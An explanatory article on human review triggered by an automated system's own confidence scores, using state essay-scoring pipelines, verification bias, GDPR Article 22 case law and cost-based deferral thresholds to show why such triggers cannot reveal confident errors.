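# Human review triggered by an automated system's own assessment of difficulty

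## How automated systems hand hard cases to people

In selective human review, an automated system decides most cases and a person decides the rest. In many such systems, the software also chooses which cases a person sees. It estimates how likely each of its decisions is to be right and sends a person only the cases where that estimate is low. Public agencies and companies adopt selective review when they have more cases than their staff can read and believe that most are simple.

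The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) runs the state's annual tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), which include English essays in grades 3 to 8 and grade 10. DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* describes the scoring procedure. Human scorers first mark thousands of essays, and a computer system learns to reproduce their marks. In grades 3 to 8, the system then gives each new essay its first score. Essays it can't score go to a human scorer.

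The procedure is recent. In 2023, people still scored the essays, and a computer gave a second score to 10% of the answers to ten essay questions as a check on the human scorers, according to Massachusetts DESE's *2023 Next-Generation MCAS and MCAS-Alt Technical Report* (2024). Those roles have since reversed. Massachusetts DESE describes the same mix of human and computer scoring for answers of one or two paragraphs on a revised version of the tests.

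### One essay, step by step

Rhode Island licenses the Massachusetts tests and uses the same main contractor. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) describes the scoring in more detail. According to the report, the procedures are identical to those in Massachusetts except where it notes a difference.

Suppose a sixth-grader submits an essay, and software screens it first. The software sends the essay straight to a person if it is off topic, copies too much of the question, contains too little English, runs past 30,000 characters, or has wording that suggests the student may be in danger. It codes a blank page as "blank" without sending it to a person.

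An essay that passes the screening goes to the scoring engine, Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade. The engine computes about 850 features of the text, from word count and spelling errors to patterns meant to capture style and smooth transitions. It uses these to give one mark from 0 to 5 for the development of ideas and another from 0 to 3 for the conventions of English. It also attaches a confidence score, which expresses how likely the output is to be right. This score is low when an essay falls between two marks, for instance when some features are typical of a 3 and others of a 4.

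The software then compares the confidence score with a threshold, below which a case goes to a person. This design sets the threshold to catch the 10% of essays with the lowest confidence scores. Those essays join a queue for the raters with the best accuracy records, and the mark they give becomes the official score. For all other essays, the engine's marks become the official score.

In any field, a trigger is the condition that sends a case to a human reviewer. The 10% rule is a self-assessment trigger, because it uses the system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong. The 30,000-character limit is an independent trigger, because it uses a character count regardless of the engine's confidence. Flagged cases are those that the self-assessment trigger sends to a person, and unflagged cases are those it leaves to the system alone. Coverage is the share of all cases that the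 system decides without a person. For these essays it is close to 90%, but the exact figure depends on how many essays the screening diverts and how many pages are blank.

A confident error is a wrong decision with a confidence score above the threshold for human review. The system does not send the decision to a reviewer and issues it with nothing to distinguish it from a correct one.

Other states run versions of the same pipeline. Texas sends people the essays with low confidence scores or unusual content, as Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains, and the Ohio Department of Education has human scorers take the responses with features that its engine does not recognize. Outside education the details differ more than the structure does:

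- In German tax assessment, risk-management software picks out returns for an official to examine, and the computer can issue the other assessments by itself.
- In medical imaging, some products report the chest X-rays that they rate as clearly normal and leave the others to a radiologist.
- Software that reads invoices and forms fills in the fields it has recognized with high confidence and shows a clerk the doubtful ones.
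- A driverless taxi that meets a scene its software cannot resolve, such as a road crew directing traffic into the wrong lane, can stop and request guidance from a remote worker.
- An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task, may run most steps unattended and pause for its user's approval at a step that the model rates as uncertain.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people take part in automated decisions, cites "Active Moderation" as a general name for the pattern in which people perform a task in the cases where the machine cannot do so reliably.

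### Why institutions choose it

The most obvious reason to automate scoring is volume. Massachusetts had about 750,000 essays to score in 2025, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). In 2023, when people still scored the essays, Massachusetts DESE listed 560 scorers at one contractor and 2,646 at another for its tests in all subjects.

A shortage of reviewers can do serious harm when the cases are claims for money. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Social Security Administration's disability program, the country's largest system of administrative adjudication. Between 2008 and 2019, most claimants who appealed waited more than a year for a result, and nearly 110,000 people died before they received a final decision. Anyone who argues for more human review has to account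 for delays like these.

The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) listed the advantages of automated scoring as faster results for parents and schools, the consistency of applying one algorithm to every essay, and "sophisticated routing techniques" for sorting essays. By then, the state had tested a scoring engine on close to 400,000 student responses that people had already scored, and the engine met or exceeded the state's criteria on nearly all measures. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024), the reasoning behind hybrid scoring is that it is cheaper and faster than human scoring alone, and as accurate.

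Evidence supports the claim about accuracy. Before the 2025 tests, the contractor compared the engine's marks with human marks on essays that had not been used to train the engine. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The Rhode Island Department of Education published figures from 0.786 to 0.935 across twenty scoring models. For half of the models, the engine agreed with human scorers more closely than two human scorers agreed with each other. But these figures are averages over samples of about 300 essays each, and a fault that affects one essay in 500 would probably not appear in such a sample.

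The practical reasons rest on a belief that routine cases need no judgement. Glaze and colleagues note a theory in public administration that AI has most effect on tasks with little discretion. They offer the disability program as a counterexample, since its decisions involve a lot of discretion and its AI tools have still proved useful. But one of its main tools checks draft decisions for about thirty kinds of quality problem and leaves the decision with an adjudicator. The tool's usefulness supports giving reviewers better tools, but doesn't show that any class of claims can do without reviewers.

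Most essays in a batch may well be routine, but the belief also assumes that someone can tell which ones to leave to the engine. In the pipeline above, the only evidence that a particular essay is routine is a number from the engine.

### Who decides what is hard

Rules that reserve "hard" or "complex" cases for people can mean quite different things, depending on who supplies the definition.

A law or a public authority can decide in advance which cases go to people by naming a category. In Massachusetts, every grade 10 essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person. The state set this rule by grade, so it applies however confident the computer is in its score. New Hampshire also chose a whole category in 2024, when it went back to human scoring for that year's essays because it had new writing prompts and its contractor had not yet trained the engine on them. A legislature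 could reserve for officials every decision that involves discretion.

The system's operator sets the share of essays that goes to people. Rhode Island puts that share at 10%, plus the screened-out essays, and New Hampshire Public Radio reports that it was usually 15 to 25% for the system New Hampshire had been using. Such shares reflect budgets and deadlines at least as much as they reflect children's writing. With a fixed share of 10%, an essay counts as hard if it is in the tenth that the engine marked with the least confidence, so people get the same number of essays whether the engine marked that year's batch well or badly.

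The engine's score determines which essays fill the quota, and it measures difficulty by how close an essay falls to the boundary between two marks, such as a 3 and a 4. An ironic essay might be hard for an experienced teacher to mark but have all the surface features of a plain 2, in which case the engine would mark it 2 with high confidence. If a law requires human review of complex cases without defining "complex", the operator's quota and the engine's score together determine which cases count as complex.

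### Whether a person looks, and how well

Debates about human oversight often fail to separate whether a person reviews a case from whether the review is any good. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement by what the person's answer can change. In "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the process but cannot otherwise affect the result. In an "endpoint action", the machine does its part and the person's answer becomes the output. "Involved interaction" consists of repeated exchanges, each of which can change what follows. Under this scheme, marking a flagged essay is an endpoint action because the rater's mark is final, while unflagged essays get no human involvement. "Human in the loop", the usual phrase for systems with a human reviewer, is therefore accurate only for the tenth of essays that are flagged.

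The same study lists ways a review can fail even when it takes place. The reviewer may be tired or short of time, may lack the power to change the outcome, or may defer to the machine out of habit, which psychologists call automation bias. To monitor accuracy, the essay contractor's system includes about one response in every twenty for which scoring leaders already have the correct score, and raters cannot tell which it is. Managers void the scores of raters who do badly on these responses and, if coaching fails, take them off the question. Only the most accurate raters get the low-confidence essays.

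Unflagged essays receive none of that care. Out of 1,000 scorable essays, 900 keep the engine's marks. If the engine is wrong on 2% of those, a figure chosen only for illustration, 18 students receive a wrong score, even if human raters score the other 100 essays perfectly.

It is unclear whether anyone reads the 900. Massachusetts DESE describes a "read-behind" score, a second reading by a trained person, on 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8, and a department spokesperson told Boston.com that the purpose is to compare the two scores and catch discrepancies. The Rhode Island Department of Education says the 10% consists of the essays the machine was least confident about, and adds in a footnote that the design "yields no paired human–machine scores". These accounts are hard to reconcile. An essay that the machine scored confidently but wrongly would have a one in ten chance of reaching a human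 reader if the 10% were chosen at random, and no chance if it were chosen by low confidence. For mathematics answers, which only people score, the contractor sends a random 10% to a second, independent scorer.

In July 2025 a teacher at the Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' preliminary scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays off by one and two points, and raised a third from zero to six out of seven. The state and its contractor traced the problem to a temporary technical issue that had affected about 1,400 essays, roughly one in 540, and the contractor had them rescored. The department did not say what confidence scores the engine had given these essays, so it is unclear whether these were confident errors. The teacher raised the alarm during a period that the state sets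 aside for districts to report discrepancies, and could do so only by having both the essays and the scores to compare. Students whose teachers make no such comparison have to rely on the scoring process itself, which for about nine essays in ten relies on the engine's estimate of its own reliability.

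## Why the trigger is circular

When a system's own assessment of difficulty triggers human review, the system helps decide when people check its work. How much this matters depends partly on whether the system can recognize an easy case without being able to decide it correctly, and on whether a bad trigger would show up in the review records. The trigger also raises the legal question of whether people whose cases nobody read have had the human involvement that the law may promise them.

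### Recognizing an easy case

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which plainly includes cars. Around the core is what Hart called a penumbra of cases, such as bicycles and roller skates, where the word alone doesn't settle the matter and someone has to exercise judgement. This suggests a natural division of labor, in which software decides the core cases and officials decide those in the penumbra.

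But someone has to decide which cases are clear and which are unclear. In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart pointed out that rules for interpreting other rules can't remove all uncertainty, because they also contain general words that need interpreting. The same is true of an instruction to send unclear cases to a person, since the word "unclear" has its own penumbra of borderline cases.

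Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), imagines a rule that makes it an offense to sleep in a railway station. One man is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning and has nodded off sitting upright. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. If sleeping is the test, the first man has clearly broken the rule and the second clearly has not. Most people would say that the rule was aimed at the second man. A program that checked only whether someone was asleep would get both cases wrong, and it would not rate either as difficult, so it would not send them for human review.

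Ronald Dworkin went further, claiming in chapter 7 of *Law's Empire* (1986) that easy cases are only special cases of hard ones. He thought that judges should read the law as a coherent set of principles, and that they do this in every case but don't notice it when the answer is obvious. Chapter 9 gives the example of a driver who exceeds the speed limit. The case is easy because every competent reading of the law gives the same answer, but a person with very different convictions about justice might not find it easy. On this view, someone has to judge a case to conclude that it is easy.

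One of Dworkin's main examples, *Riggs v. Palmer*, illustrates the problem. In 1882, Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The state's highest court nevertheless refused Palmer the inheritance in 1889, over a dissent. Software that checked a will for signatures and witnesses would have passed this one with high confidence. To flag it, the software would have needed information about how the grandfather died and a way to identify why that mattered, which would have required most of the reasoning needed to decide the case.

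If Dworkin is right, a system can sort easy cases from hard ones only as well as it can judge them, so it will tend to miss difficulty in the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

One reply is that recognizing difficulty is often much easier than resolving it. A nurse at an emergency desk can tell that a patient with chest pain needs a doctor without knowing the diagnosis. Software can detect that an essay is in Portuguese without being able to mark it. Frederick Schauer, in *Easy Cases* (1985), argued that legal scholars exaggerate how hard the law is because they study disputes that reached the courts, and people rarely litigate a question with a plain answer. Dworkin conceded that nobody needs to work through a question whose answer they already know.

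The reply is right that one half of the task, spotting a known sign of difficulty, takes little judgement. The nurse does this with chest pain. Sending someone home with a headache takes much more judgement, because it means ruling out the rare hemorrhage that can cause this common symptom. A self-assessment trigger does both jobs. The operator treats each case the trigger leaves unflagged as needing no human review, and there may be no visible sign that this is a mistake.

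The trigger is therefore only partly circular, because a system can be bad at deciding some cases and still good at detecting that it is bad at them. The Massachusetts essay engine can detect its difficulty with essays that fall between two marks, but not with irony or any other quality that its features fail to capture. How many of a system's mistakes go undetected in this way is an empirical question, and an operator might expect to find the answer in the review records.

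### What the review records leave out

Suppose that a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions. It flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 200 of those are wrong. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the reviewers are always right. Nobody looks at the other 9,000. The agency wants to know what share of all the errors its trigger caught, which depends on how many errors there are among the unflagged cases:

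| Errors among the 9,000 unflagged cases | Error rate among unflagged cases | Errors in all 10,000 cases | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |
| 90 | 1% | 290 | 69% |
| 900 | 10% | 1,100 | 18% |
| 1,800 | 20% | 2,000 | 10% |

Every row has the same review record, with 1,000 cases reviewed and 200 corrected. In the last row, the trigger is worthless, because an agency that picked 1,000 cases at random would also expect to find 200 errors.

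Let *u* be the error rate among unflagged cases. Errors the trigger caught make up 2% of all decisions, and errors it missed make up 0.9 × *u*, so the share of errors caught is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9*u*). The agency knows every number in this formula except *u*, which it cannot learn by reviewing flagged cases more carefully.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. If reviewers find 300 errors among the flagged cases next year, the trigger may have become better at catching mistakes, or the software may be making more of them everywhere. An agency could cite the 300 corrections as proof of strong oversight in either case. Some operators, such as Rhode Island, can't count the engine's errors even among the flagged essays, because their designs don't provide paired human and machine scores.

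The confidence scores give a good estimate of *u* if they are well calibrated, meaning that decisions scored 99% are right 99 times in 100. An average score of 99% across the 9,000 unflagged cases would then imply about 90 errors among them. But the agency still needs to find out whether the scores are calibrated for these cases. It may have checked calibration on older cases before launch, which is real evidence, but that check can't show whether this year's claims resemble the older ones.

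Medical statisticians call the same problem verification bias. Doctors often confirm a cheap test with an expensive or invasive one, such as a biopsy, but mostly when the cheap test is positive. A researcher who looks only at patients who had both tests will overestimate the cheap test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes described the bias and a correction for it in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (1983).

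Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 are positive. Doctors biopsy all 100 and find disease in 50. Of the 900 who are negative, doctors biopsy only 90 and find disease in 2. Among people who had a biopsy, the test detected 50 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 96%. But those 90 people represent all 900 who tested negative, so the 2 cases among them represent about 20. The corrected sensitivity is 50 out of 70, or 71%.

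This correction works only if doctors chose the 90 on the basis of the test result and other recorded information. If they picked people who looked ill in ways no one recorded, the 2 cases don't represent the rest. The method also needs some biopsies in the negative group. A trigger based only on self-assessment provides no equivalent, because no one reviews the unflagged cases. Every error the benefits agency knows about came from a flagged case, so the uncorrected calculation gives its trigger a sensitivity of 100%, and the agency has no data to correct that figure.

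A test can miss more cases than people who have used it for years expect. Doctors long treated a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level of 4.0 nanograms per milliliter as the usual threshold for a prostate biopsy, so they rarely biopsied men below it. *Prevalence of Prostate Cancer among Men with a Prostate-Specific Antigen Level ≤4.0 ng per Milliliter* (2004), by Ian Thompson, Donna Pauler and colleagues, reports on a trial that did. Of 2,950 men whose PSA had stayed at or below the threshold for seven years, and whose physical examinations had been normal, 449 had prostate cancer, or about 15%. Doctors could not have learned this rate by biopsying only men above the threshold. The finding didn't prove that the threshold was in the wrong place, because only 67 of the cancers were high-grade and many of the rest might never have caused harm.

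*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, describes a related difficulty in comparing algorithms with judges who make bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Researchers therefore can't simply test an algorithm on past defendants, because the judges' choices determined which outcomes anyone could observe, and the judges may have relied on information missing from the data, such as a defendant's behavior in court.

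Their solution, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. If courts assign cases at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers start with the most lenient judge, whose decisions left the most outcomes to observe. They use the algorithm to choose more people to jail from among those this judge released, until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's.

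A single scoring engine with one threshold offers no such comparison. Its operator could change the threshold, but would learn only about the cases that the change adds to review. If an essay program went from reviewing the 10% of essays with the lowest confidence scores to reviewing the lowest 25%, its operator would learn about the additional 15% and still know nothing about the remaining 75%. Those essays have the highest confidence scores, so it would be risky to assume that the error rate keeps falling smoothly as confidence rises.

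The problem is milder where mistakes come to light without a reviewer. A lender eventually finds out which approved borrowers default, whatever confidence score their applications had, although it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. No later event shows that an essay was scored wrongly, and the 2025 Massachusetts faults came to light only because of the teacher in Lowell.

### People whose cases nobody read

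The law mostly deals with individual decisions, so it approaches the problem from the perspective of the person affected. Article 22(1) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

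Article 22 allows an organization to make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organization relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

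In the example, 9,000 claimants received a decision that no person had looked at. The benefits agency could still argue that its process is not "solely" automated. It could fairly say that people are involved, since its trained reviewers have the power to change decisions and use it 200 times. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, listed five complications that arise when Article 22 is applied to a process with several stages. One is that human input may be adequate overall while a subset of people still receive fully automated decisions.

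The article's wording favors those 9,000 people. It gives the right to "the data subject", the person whose data the organization uses, and it concerns "a decision", both in the singular. An official who carefully reads one person's claim has contributed nothing to the decision on another's. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes this view of recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*, which explains that one application process can give some candidates meaningful human involvement and others none. For example, a manager may consider a successful candidate's full profile but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score.

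Some governments limit the damage by automating only favorable decisions. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization system for visitors who don't need a visa. The system checks each application against databases and risk profiles, and issues the authorization automatically if it finds no match. An official decides the other applications, so a refusal always involves a person. Norway's immigration directorate handles some family immigration and citizenship applications similarly. Article 22 probably covers these automatic approvals, since it does not mention adverse effects, while the parallel EU law on police data does. But the automated part of such a system can only err by wrongly approving an application, which the applicant is unlikely to complain about.

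Binns and Veale's other complications also affect systems that sort cases for human attention. One is the question of which step counts as the decision. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials scrutinized applicants with higher risk levels more closely. Two organizations challenged the tool as discriminatory, and the Home Office dropped it before a court could hear the case. According to Palmiotto, the Home Office had replied to the challenge that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Anyone who operates a trigger could give the same answer, since a trigger only determines who will look at a case.

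It is also unclear whether a decision counts as significant because of what it could do to people, or only because of what it did to a particular person. The narrower reading would be hard to apply to confident errors. If a claimant counted as significantly affected only when the software wrongly refused a benefit, the agency would have to know which refusals were wrong before it knew who had the right to a safeguard, and it doesn't know, because nobody reviewed them. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance suggests a sensible solution. It gives the example of an automated decision to freeze a bank account, which may be serious for one customer and trivial for another. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the draft encourages organizations to give everyone safeguards unless they are confident that they can accurately identify who is significantly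 affected.

The remaining two complications concern the early stages of a process. First, an automated step can rule out an outcome before any person is involved, as when software discards job applications and a manager then chooses freely among the rest. Second, lawyers who focus on the final step may overlook how much the earlier ones shaped it. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article in Jotwell in 2022, called this second problem perhaps the most significant. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could produce clear and consistent answers for many realistic cases.

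### The SCHUFA judgment

The first major case on this question to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) was about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

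In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that division of responsibility. Article 22(1) applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, so the CJEU held that the score played a "determining role" and that producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could avoid Article 22 by calling its score mere preparation, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

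In the same judgment, the CJEU held that Article 22(1) is in principle a prohibition, not a right that people have to invoke. Before the ruling, Davis and Schwemer (2023) had described this as an open question in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*. The distinction matters for unflagged cases, because people who don't know that a machine decided their case are unlikely to invoke a right.

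For selective review, the judgment bears most directly on the flagged cases. If reviewers see the software's proposed answer and adopt it almost every time, the software may be playing the determining role even though a person approves the result. The court's extended reading isn't needed for unflagged cases, where the software's output is already the final decision. The court did not consider whether sorting cases for review can itself be a decision. Its reasoning weakens an operator's claim that sorting is mere preparation, but a lawyer would still have to show that the sorting largely determined the outcome. Palmiotto expects the "determining role" test to be harder to apply outside lending, because the evidence that banks had little discretion was unusually clear.

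### Changes in 2025 and 2026

UK guidance now comes closer to answering the question about sorting. The ICO's *What is ADM*, part of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a system that predicts patients' risk levels and triages them accordingly. The draft classes this as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved in the triage. A self-assessment trigger differs from that example because it sorts cases by a prediction about the software's own answer, rather than about a person's health. Another part of the draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, says that a decision involves evaluating or analyzing personal information, and that applying a rule set by a human is not enough. By that standard, applying a 30,000-character limit to essays would probably not be a decision. Sorting applications by a confidence score that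 software computes from their content might be, if leaving an application to the machine has serious enough consequences.

For human involvement to count, the draft also requires reviewers to review a decision before the organization applies it to the person and to be able to change the outcome, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* explains. Reviewing one claimant's case meets neither requirement for another claimant.

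Meanwhile, the UK has relaxed the rule itself. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the old restrictions now apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information. For most other significant decisions, organizations can rely on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using data if they keep the safeguards, including the right to human intervention. This makes it easier for an agency to leave its 9,000 unflagged cases to software, and much of the claimants' protection then comes from their right to contest a decision afterwards.

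The EU has considered a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* describes a provision that would have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. A draft compromise among the member states removed that provision, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, before the European Parliament had agreed its own. Neither the provision nor its removal addresses people whose cases are decided automatically within a process that sends other cases to humans.

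### What a circular trigger can still do

Self-assessment triggers can still be useful despite this circularity. In the benefits example, a reviewer finds an error in one flagged case out of five. If the software makes 90 errors in the other 9,000 cases, the reviewer would find only one error per 100 unflagged cases on average, so reviewing flagged cases is twenty times as productive. Even with 900 errors among the unflagged cases, flagged cases are twice as likely to be wrong. An agency that can do only 1,000 reviews and wants to correct as many mistakes as possible should therefore use the scores.

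But the agency can't tell from its review records whether the trigger makes reviewers twenty times as productive or only twice, or whether it helps at all. High confidence scores on the cases the software kept don't answer the question either, since a system that overrates its own answers would also produce high scores. Without knowing the error rate among unflagged cases, the agency can still justify the trigger as a way to spend a limited review budget, but it can't justify the claim that those cases are safe to leave alone. To learn that rate, someone has to check cases that the trigger did not select, and the most direct way is to draw a random sample of them.

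## How confidence scores and thresholds select cases

A self-assessment trigger compares a confidence score with a threshold. Engineers can compute the score in several ways, and an operator can set the threshold based on how serious mistakes would be, how many reviewers are available or a target error rate. These choices can change which cases people review even when the software's answers stay the same.

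### Where the score comes from

Most classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, compute a probability for each possible answer. An essay-marking classifier might give 62% to a mark of 3, 30% to a 4 and 8% to all other marks combined. It would output the 3, and the simplest confidence score is that answer's probability, 62%. Another score uses entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes software that computes entropy separately for each medical condition, so it can report one finding on an X-ray and leave another to a radiologist.

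Engineers can also train several models on the same task and measure how much their answers differ. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this method among many others. Confidence is high if five models all give an essay a 3, and low if they give it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4. This works only if the models make different mistakes, and five models trained on the same human marks may all fail to detect irony in the same essay.

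A separate model can predict the first system's errors. Engineers train it on past cases labeled by whether the first system got them right, and it learns which features tend to accompany mistakes. It may detect patterns that the first system's probabilities don't reflect. But its training data must include confident errors, and an agency that has reviewed only flagged cases has no examples of them.

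Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens and compute probabilities for each one. For multiple-choice questions, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) bases the confidence score on the probability of the chosen option. Token probabilities are less informative for longer answers, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, each of them improbable.

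An operator can instead ask a language model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks words, and count how often the most common answer appears. Nine matching answers give a score of 90%. The score measures consistency, so it can be high even when the answer is wrong. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used eight setups of OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic. For 191 of the questions, all eight setups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label.

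The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) required 16 AI agents to give a confidence percentage with each of their answers to 750 questions. One agent used only five different percentages, and another used 36. Some of Google's Gemini models gave 100% on up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate cases that share a score.

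Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difficulty. A case is ambiguous when a model can't reliably tell which answer is right, and novel when it is unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier's probabilities can reveal ambiguity but contain little information about novelty. For example, an essay in an unfamiliar format may fall far from any boundary between marks and so get a high confidence score.

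### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose that a wrong decision costs *E*, a review costs *R*, and the reviewer is always right. If the system's decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, leaving it unreviewed has an expected cost of *p* × *E*, so review is cheaper when *p* × *E* > *R*, or *p* > *R*/*E*. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of it in 1970.

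For a benefits agency, a wrong decision might cost $400 on average, including the harm to the claimant, and a review might cost $20. The cut-off is a 5% chance of error (20/400), so the agency should review every case with a confidence score below 95%. A case with a 3% chance of error has an expected cost of $12, less than the $20 review. At 10%, the expected cost is $40, and a review saves $20.

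Real reviewers make mistakes. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker is perfect. More generally, a case should go to a person when the system's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than the cost of the referral, as *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *h*, a reviewed case costs *R* + *h* × *E*, and the condition becomes:

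*p* > *R*/*E* + *h*

With *h* at 8%, each reviewed case costs 20 + 0.08 × 400 = $52, and the cut-off rises from 5% to 13%, so the confidence threshold falls from 95% to 87%. The agency should now leave the case with a 10% chance of error to the software, because that costs $40 instead of $52.

When reviewers make more errors, fewer cases are worth reviewing, but it may be worth spending more on each review. If a second reader doubled the cost of a review to $40 and cut the reviewers' error rate to 2%, a reviewed case would cost $48, compared with $52 with one reader. The agency also needs to measure reviewers' error rate on flagged cases, which may be harder than average for people too. A reviewer who errs on 8% of ordinary claims might err on 15% of flagged ones, which would raise the cut-off to 20%.

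The cost of an error can depend on the type of decision. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $2,000, a wrong approval costs $400, and a review costs $20 and catches every error. Review is then worthwhile for refusals with more than a 1% chance of error and approvals with more than a 5% chance, so a single threshold for both would be hard to justify.

Chow's rule also requires the true probability of error, which nobody knows exactly in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the rule depends only on which side of the cut-off a case falls, so an inexact estimate can still lead to the right decision. With a cut-off of 5%, an estimate of 3% leads to the right decision if the true figure is 1%, but to the wrong one if it is 15%.

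### Comparing the system with its reviewer

A single error rate for reviewers assumes that they are equally good at every case. Suppose that the agency knew both error rates for each of these claims, with the same costs as before:

| Claim | System's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Net saving from review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 45% | −$40 |
| B | 30% | 5% | $80 |
| C | 12% | 1% | $24 |

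A confidence threshold of 87% flags claims A and B for human review and leaves C to the software. The agency would do better to review B and C, because claim A is hard for human reviewers as well as the software, and the software is slightly better at it.

Learning-to-defer methods try to compare the system with a human expert on each case. Mozannar and Sontag developed an influential version in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). In the simplest setting, where review costs nothing, the system should hand over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. Engineers give the classifier an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary answers. They train it on cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's answer, and training strengthens the "defer" output on cases the expert got right. In use, a case goes to the expert if "defer"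 scores at least as high as every ordinary answer.

Engineers could train the classifier first, then compare its confidence with a separate estimate of the expert's reliability. Mozannar and Sontag object that this classifier can't adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. If engineers train the classifier together with the rule for deferring to the expert, a classifier with limited capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong.

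These methods need human decisions on a wide range of cases, including ones that staff would normally never see. They also need the reviewer's performance to stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own system sends an expert fewer cases when that expert's recent record worsens. It was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts in these tests were simulated.

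Learning to defer makes better use of reviewers but does little to catch confident errors, because the system still estimates its own chance of being wrong. If the agency's software estimates a 1% chance that it has a claim wrong, the claim can't qualify for review, because even a perfect reviewer would be expected to save only $4, less than the review costs.

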